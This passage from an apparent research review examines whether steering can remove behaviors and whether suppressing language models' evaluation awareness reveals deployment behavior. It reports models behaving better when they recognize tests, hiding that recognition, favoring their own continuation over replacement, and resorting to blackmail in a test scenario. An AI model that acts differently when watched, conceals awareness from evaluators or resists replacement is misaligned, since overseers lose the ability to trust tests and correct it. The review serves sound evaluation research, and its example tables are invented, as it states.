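Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with rules at four levels, then fine-tuned them on text that omitted half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules when writing but still understood them when reading. They showed this partly with a probe trained only on the rules that were kept. The probe also worked on the omitted rules, which it cannot simply have learned itself.

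When Luo and colleagues restored the full grammar, the models relearned the upper three levels much faster than untrained networks learned them. But they relearned the lowest level more slowly than untrained networks did, even though their representations of the deleted rules were intact. Fine-tuning had made those rules very improbable, and the new training first had to undo that. Slow relearning can therefore reflect strong suppression instead of deletion.

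An untrained network is also a poor control for the upper levels, because the fine-tuned models had already learned half of the grammar. A fairer control would be a model trained from the start on only the rules the researchers kept. The comparison comes from a single run.

### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Luo and colleagues found that the representations did eventually degrade, after many times more training than it took to suppress the behavior. They explain the delay by the way small changes to the weights accumulate. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is then:

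consistent steps: t = D / η

random steps: t = (D / η)²

Tripling the learning rate should make a change caused by consistent steps happen in a third of the time, and a change caused by random steps in a ninth of the time. In the experiments, suppression of the behavior followed the pattern for consistent steps, and degradation of the representations followed the pattern for random steps. This supports the view that training suppresses a behavior because doing so lowers the loss, while the knowledge behind the behavior erodes as random steps accumulate.

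Unlearning usually ends soon after the behavior disappears, which on this account is long before the knowledge erodes. Luo and colleagues saw the same order in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French within 100 steps and lost its ability to represent French only later. If they returned French to the training data before that loss, the model wrote French again immediately, but it recovered much more slowly if they waited until afterwards. Both models were small, and the fine-tuning only narrowed the data, so the time scales may differ when researchers train a large model specifically to forget something.

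### A worked case

In an invented example, a model shows some behavior on 60 percent of prompts. A researcher suppresses one component, adjusting the strength until the rate falls to 5 percent, then tests the model on new response formats, where the unsteered rate is also 60 percent.

| Suppressed | Tuning prompts | New formats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| First component | 5% | 35% |
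| First and second components | not tested | 6% |
| First component and a matched random one | not tested | 34% |

The model still produces the behavior in 35 percent of cases, so general damage cannot be the main explanation. This result also rules out removal by the first component alone, at least over these formats. It rules out deletion too, as would switching the steering off.

Rerouting is consistent with all the results. The second component seems to support the behavior that remained. Damaging a random component did not reduce that behavior, which suggests that the extra damage alone did not cause the drop. With 200 prompts per condition, the gap between 35 and 34 percent is two answers, which could easily be chance.

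Alternatively, steering may suppress the first component less in the new formats. Its normal activation may be higher there, so that the same steering strength amounts to a smaller dose, and the second component may be a later stage of the same route. The researcher can check this by measuring the dose in both sets of prompts and by suppressing the second component alone. If suppressing only the second component leaves the rate in the new formats at 55 percent, then suppressing the components separately lowers the rate by 25 and 5 points, while suppressing both lowers it by 54. A difference that large would suggest two routes, each able to produce much of the behavior without the other. If suppressing only the second component lowers the rate to 6 percent, the behavior in these formats depends on that component whether or not the first is active.

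Masking also remains a possible explanation if the scorer looked only for certain phrases. The researcher would have to score the decisions again. They would also have to check that the model can still answer harmless questions in the new formats, since the second component might be needed to use those formats at all.

This evidence best supports the conclusion that the model reroutes the behavior when the researcher suppresses the first component, and that suppressing both components nearly removes it from the tested formats. Further tests could still overturn the second part of that conclusion. The researcher used the new formats to find the second component, so they no longer show whether the result extends to unseen formats, and the rate might return to 30 percent on a third set. The behavior might also return later in long answers. Finally, a single random component is a weak control,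 because suppressing another of the same size in the same layer might have reduced the rate to 15 percent.

### Routes that nobody tested

No number of experiments can rule out another route to the behavior, because there are far too many possible prompts and combinations of components to test. If removal meant that no route exists under any conditions, nobody could ever show that a behavior had been removed.

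A claim that a behavior has been removed therefore has to state the conditions it covers. For the worked case, it might read: "With both components suppressed at this strength, the behavior appeared in at most 10 percent of answers of up to 500 tokens, in these eight formats and three languages. Suppressing any one of the 20 next most influential components did not lower the rate further." Finding the behavior often in one of the eight formats would refute this claim, but finding it in a ninth would only show the claim's limits. A developer who needs the behavior to stay absent in another format has to test that format.

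The range should also include how sensitive the search was. Lee and colleagues could compare their measures because they knew which of their 60 models had learned the target facts. A steering researcher can do something similar by training several copies of a model to produce a behavior by a known second route, suppressing the first, and counting how often the search finds the second. Failing to find a second route in the real model is some evidence that none exists if the search found 19 of 20 planted routes, but little evidence if it found only 8. Planted routes may be easier to find than natural ones, so the count probably overestimates the search's sensitivity.

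## A test case: suppressing a model's awareness of being evaluated

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it will in real use. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave better than it otherwise would. (The term describes activations and behavior, and does not imply consciousness.) Some evaluators therefore suppress the internal signal of being tested and run the test again. If the model behaves worse, they suspect that its good behavior depended on recognizing the test.

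The problem already affects real evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. But a model that says this less often does not necessarily recognize fewer tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent.

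### The inference and its premises

Researchers usually compute a direction from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other describing real use, and steer the model toward real use. To learn about deployment this way, they need four premises:

1. The direction carries the model's recognition of the test.
2. Steering along it removes that recognition.
3. Steering changes nothing else that affects the behavior.
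4. A model that does not recognize the test behaves as it would in deployment.

*Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2026) provides the best evidence for the whole inference. Hua and colleagues used a *model organism*, a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. Training on about 90 million tokens of synthetic documents taught it to write Python type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) during tests but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any interaction with a particular fictional company as a test.

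Hua and colleagues made a steering vector by averaging the difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". Steering toward the "real user" prompts made the model write fewer type hints, even when its prompt contained a cue that it was being tested.

This is strong evidence because Hua and colleagues knew how the model organism behaved in deployment and could check the steered behavior against it. But because type hints have nothing to do with safety, the experiment could not show whether the same steering would also weaken refusals directly, regardless of whether the model recognized the test.

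### Reading awareness and steering it

Heidari and colleagues applied the same 16 pairs to six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used the AUROC to measure how well the direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer.

However, the direction hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

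Steering toward the test side increased the mentions by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in the steered models. Steering toward real use did not consistently reduce them, because they were already close to zero.

A direction that changes awareness when researchers add it does not necessarily carry awareness in the unsteered model. Donnelly and colleagues found that the direction from Hua and colleagues' pairs steered their own model organism better than the alternatives did, without harming its performance. But when they used the same direction as a readout just before the model began reasoning, its median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.485, about chance, while the best other readout at that point reached 0.717. The model might recognize the evaluation later, while reasoning, but steering could also work by activating a route that is normally dormant. Successful steering is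 therefore weak evidence for the first premise.

### A marker in place of words

Donnelly and colleagues built their organism to reveal when a model is aware of being tested but does not say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that put § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep using § in its answers but leave thoughts about testing out of its written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers containing § when the prompt identified the model as a member of that family.

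| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered toward deployment | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

On MMLU, the unsteered organism's reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question in only 17 percent of cases, although nearly every answer had the marker. An evaluator who counted those mentions would greatly underestimate how often the model recognized a test. If steering then eliminated the mentions, the evaluator might mistake masking for a loss of recognition, even though the marker remained in 90.6 percent of answers.

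The marker is also limited because it appears mostly on prompts that look like exam questions. Its rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test-like questions, but −0.09 with remarks about someone's intent to evaluate the model. The original model made remarks of the second kind mainly on safety benchmarks, so the marker is least informative on those benchmarks, which matter most here. The low rate on HarmBench after steering is therefore not good evidence that steering removes the model's awareness of being evaluated on safety tests.

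A model's awareness of being evaluated can also affect its behavior when the model doesn't mention it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates directions for recognizing a situation from directions for choosing an action. In a model organism, steering along a recognition direction increased the behavior associated with tests, but mentions of testing did not rise in proportion.

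### Suppressing awareness can suppress refusal

For safety tests, the third premise is the most doubtful. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looked for neurons that were unusually active or inactive while a model wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers then held the top 5,000 at their average values from the rest of the model's reasoning. Across several models and benchmarks, between 12.6 and 51.8 percent of answers mentioned testing before this change, and at most 1.4 percent did afterward. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

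In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals, even in answers that had never mentioned testing. Feng and colleagues estimate that the loss of written mentions of testing explains only 4 to 10 percent of this drop. To measure the direct effect on refusal, they repeated the intervention but left each MLP block's output along the refusal direction unchanged. This restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of testing stayed rare.

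Suppose an evaluator suppresses these neurons and the refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 80 to 60 percent. By these estimates, about 10 of the 20 percentage points come from a direct effect on refusal and 1 or 2 from losing the written mentions. If these effects add up, the remaining 8 or 9 points might reflect unstated awareness or some other disturbance. The evaluator would be wrong to treat the full 20-point drop as evidence of hidden misbehavior.

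Feng and colleagues also measured unstated awareness with a probe, which separated descriptions of testing from descriptions of deployment with an AUROC of 0.814. Before the model began reasoning, replacing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while replacing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. A good part of the apparent loss of awareness may therefore come from disturbing that many neurons, regardless of which ones.

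### Sycophancy and scheming

A direction can also raise measured awareness without being specific to it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why models behave differently under observation. One explanation is scheming, in which a model hides its goals to protect them. Another is sycophancy, in which a model does what it thinks researchers want.

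In one experiment, researchers told GPT-OSS-20B to write type hints if it suspected a test, then gave it 100 programming prompts. Half included text in the style of an AI researcher, and half included text in the style of an ordinary user. They steered the model with sparse autoencoder features related either to sycophancy, such as concern about ratings, or to scheming, such as concern about detection. Both kinds of feature raised the model's measured awareness of being tested by a similar amount.

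This counts against specificity, since an evaluator who saw awareness rise after adding a "scheming" feature could not conclude that scheming was involved. The F1 score that Baek and colleagues used is also an imperfect measure. It combines the share of researcher-style prompts that the model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A model that wrote type hints in every answer would score 0.67 without distinguishing the two styles. A rise toward 0.67 could therefore mean that steering made type hints more common rather than making the model better at recognizing tests.

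### Self-preservation when awareness is rare

Suppression sometimes changes nothing, which is also hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with one that scored better on average. Each model answered the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favored whichever system it was playing.

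The researchers followed Hua and colleagues' approach to suppress two models' awareness of being evaluated, then steered in the opposite direction. The table also shows how often the output contained phrases such as "this is a test".

| Steering | Nemotron 49B: self-preservation | Nemotron 49B: test phrases | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: self-preservation | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: test phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
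| None | 56.7% | 0.8% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Against awareness | 56.2% | 0.7% | 22.4% | 0.6% |
| Toward awareness | 39.9% | 5.2% | 27.0% | 1.3% |

If the models had shown less self-preservation because they recognized the test, suppressing that recognition should have raised the rate of self-preservation. The rate did not rise in either model, and Migliarini and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that recognizing the test reduced self-preservation.

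The result for Nemotron has at least two possible explanations. The model may rarely have recognized the test, leaving almost nothing to suppress, or it may have recognized the test without mentioning it, and the steering may not have removed that recognition. Heidari and colleagues tested Hua and colleagues' direction on a Nemotron model of the same size. At the prompt's last token, the direction separated tests from real use no better than chance beyond the earliest layers. Averaging over all tokens worked better in the middle layers.

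The fall to 39.9 percent shows that steering *toward* awareness can be sufficient to change the decision, but not that awareness affected the unsteered model. The effect might not even be specific to awareness. A model that chose at random would have a self-preservation rate of 25 percent, so any steering that made Nemotron's choices noisier would lower its rate, and the comparison did not include random directions.

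Qwen's results fit this concern, since steering in either direction brought its rate close to 25 percent. But Qwen's unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so both changes could be due to chance.

Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt changes a model's awareness without directly editing its activations. It lowered Qwen3-30B-Thinking's average rate from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, but the rate of a version without extended reasoning rose slightly, from 76.6 to 78.7 percent. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) also found that the effect of test awareness on safety behavior differs between models, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. A null result in Nemotron is therefore little evidence about other models.

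### What developers report

Anthropic has published several results of this kind in its system cards, which describe a model's testing at release. Tim Hua, the first author of the type-hint study, discusses the two cards from 2025 in *Tim Hua's shortform*. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the findings in Anthropic's system card for that model (2026), and *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

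| Model | Behavior after suppressing awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Misaligned responses sometimes increased |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Little change in misaligned responses |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Modestly more cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | More cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation |

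In both 2026 models in the table, the main change was in how readily the model complied with harmful requests. We would expect this if the models refused more when they recognized a test, but also if suppression weakened refusal directly, as it did in QwQ-32B. Limited effects on deception and power-seeking do not distinguish between the two explanations, because those behaviors may depend less on refusal.

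Anthropic offers two interpretations of the result for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, which it would also do in deployment. In that case, suppression would remove a safeguard that the model has in real use.

Hua suggested that Anthropic should steer Opus 4.5 until it stopped mentioning tests altogether, perhaps by steering several layers at once. He expected stated and unstated awareness to fall together, especially with a direction computed from contrasting prompts. Another commenter objected that steering might stop the mentions by making the model less likely to voice awareness it still had. Stronger steering is also likely to cause more side effects, since *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which compares many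 steering methods, found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect.

### Vectors about bookshelves

An AISI team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weights model, to see how much misbehavior unrelated vectors cause. The team used a scenario in which an AI assistant can resort to blackmail. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a machine-generated summary of the team's post, unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as awareness vectors did.

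One of these vectors came from the difference between putting a book on the top shelf and putting it on the bottom shelf. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led the model to commit blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf prevented it and often made the model write that it was in a test. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

The bookshelf vector may have happened to overlap with the model's representation of awareness, which would explain why it changed both the mentions of testing and the blackmail. But an evaluator who tried only the awareness vector would have attributed the whole effect to awareness.

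The vectors may also work differently in other models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering strategies from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5. Only the one that contrasted fiction with reality transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. The paper also tested a new vector that could raise or lower awareness. This vector reduced harmfulness at every strength, so lower awareness does not always come with greater harmfulness.

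### Models also suspect tests in deployment

Even a perfectly specific intervention might not reproduce deployment conditions, because models sometimes suspect a test during real use. Donnelly and colleagues tested the original Qwen model on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and for 9.5 percent of them its reasoning mentioned that someone intended to evaluate it. Some of those users may have been testing a model, but users would also do that in deployment. An evaluator who suppresses all awareness of being evaluated may therefore measure a state that seldom occurs in deployment.

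"Being tested" can also mean different things to a model. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* found that steering Qwen3.6-27B toward the idea that a machine would grade its answers made its behavior worse. A model might behave well when it recognizes a safety test and badly when it expects automatic grading. A vector that suppresses both ideas could then raise or lower misbehavior, depending on which effect is stronger.

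### From suspicion to measurement

The evidence supports using suppression to look for problems. If a model misbehaves more under suppression than under many unrelated vectors, its behavior in realistic conditions deserves closer study. But evaluators cannot yet treat the rate of misbehavior under suppression as an estimate of the rate in deployment. If suppression doesn't change the model's behavior, that is reassuring only if evaluators also show that the model recognized the test beforehand and that suppression removed this recognition.

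The most useful next experiment would extend Hua and colleagues' design to refusal. Researchers could train two models to refuse requests that a harmless but clear rule forbids, one only when it recognizes a test and the other in all settings. They would then suppress awareness of being evaluated in both models, using a vector computed before this training, and compare the results with those of many unrelated vectors.

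They would also need to measure how the models behave when they do not recognize a test. They could use a simulation like the one in Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. The table shows, with invented numbers, the percentage of forbidden requests that each model answers.

| Model | Realistic simulation | Recognizable test | Test with awareness suppressed | Test with unrelated vectors (average) |
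|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule only in tests | 40 | 5 | 36 | 9 |
| Follows the rule everywhere | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

In this case, suppression would have revealed how the first model behaves in deployment without making the second look much worse than it is. But if the second model also answered 36 percent of the requests under suppression, the intervention itself would be disrupting refusals. A similar increase in a commercial model would then not be evidence that it behaves worse when it does not recognize a test.
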